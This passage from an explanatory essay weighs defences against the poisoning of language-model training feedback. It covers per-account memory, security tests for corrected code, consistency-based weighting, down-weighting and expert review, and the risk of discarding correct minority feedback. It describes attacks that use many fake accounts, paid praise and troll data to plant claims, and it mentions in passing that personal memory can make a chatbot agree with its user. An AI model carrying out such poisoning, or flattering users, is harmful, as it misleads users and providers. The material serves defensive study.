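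Keeping each user's corrections within their account, as CIPHER does with its written preferences, protects other users best, because the attacker's 50 accounts would then mislead only the attacker. It also suits corrections such as "Hi Marta", which shouldn't affect anyone else's emails. But if the model gets a contract clause wrong, every user has to correct it separately. Personal memory can also make a chatbot more likely to agree with its user.

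Checks work best for code, where a provider can run tests on the corrected version before training on it. But tests detect only the problems they check for. The insecure programs from Hillel and colleagues' attack would have passed ordinary functional tests, so the provider would need security tests too.

Providers can mix these designs. They can apply corrections about greetings and tone only to the user's own account, test corrections to code, and check factual corrections with a person or against a trusted source. This seems more promising than a single filter, because an attacker who wants to plant a claim about a company can't reach the shared model just by making more accounts. But no published study compares the designs on the same feedback, so the amount of improvement lost is unknown.

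### When the unusual feedback is right

Most of these defences treat unusual feedback as suspicious, but the unusual user is sometimes the only one who is right. If a thousand people approve an answer about a medicine and one pharmacist corrects the dose, a filter based on agreement would discard the correction. People with minority tastes, dialects or political views also risk having their feedback discarded, even when there is no right answer. Some evidence supports this concern. In Ju and colleagues' main test, nearly half of what the best filter removed was not troll data, and RGPO classified people with few labels as unreliable. Methods that reverse untrusted people's votes might even count a minority's sincere votes as support for the opposite view.

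One reply is to judge people by their own consistency, not by whether they agree with the majority. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) suggests checking whether someone gives the same answer later, under a different wording or with the options in a different order. It then splits the variation in people's judgements into two parts:

$$\text{Var}(r) = \text{Var}_{\text{artifact}} + \text{Var}_{\text{preference}}.$$

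Some disagreement in feedback comes from people who contradict themselves, and some comes from people who disagree with others but hold steady views. A provider could give less weight to the first group without also discounting the second. This is fairer to minorities, and it should help with careless ratings. It does little against deliberate attacks, because someone paid to praise an airline will praise it however the questions are ordered or worded. Users would also have to answer the same questions more than once.

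A provider can also reduce the weight of doubtful feedback instead of deleting it. Ju and colleagues also tried a method that keeps every message but trains partly on the model's own predictions rather than only on users' labels. With no trolls in the data, it left the error rate at 4%, while removing doubtful users raised it to 6%. Against the basic trolls, however, it cut the error only to 24%, twice the rate the best filter achieved. Lower weights wouldn't help the pharmacist either, because one correction against a thousand approvals would have little effect even at full weight.

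It is better to send unusual factual corrections for review. The provider can look up the correct dose, and a rare correction from a user with a good record is worth four minutes of an expert's time. Matters of taste may have no right answer to look up, so the provider has less reason to impose the majority's choice on everyone. It could keep those preferences in the user's own account, where the majority can't override them and an attacker gains nothing by imitating a minority view. Disputes that combine facts and values, such as what to say about a contested election, are harder. Someone still has to decide which feedback is poison and which is dissent, because account limits and robust loss functions can't tell them apart.
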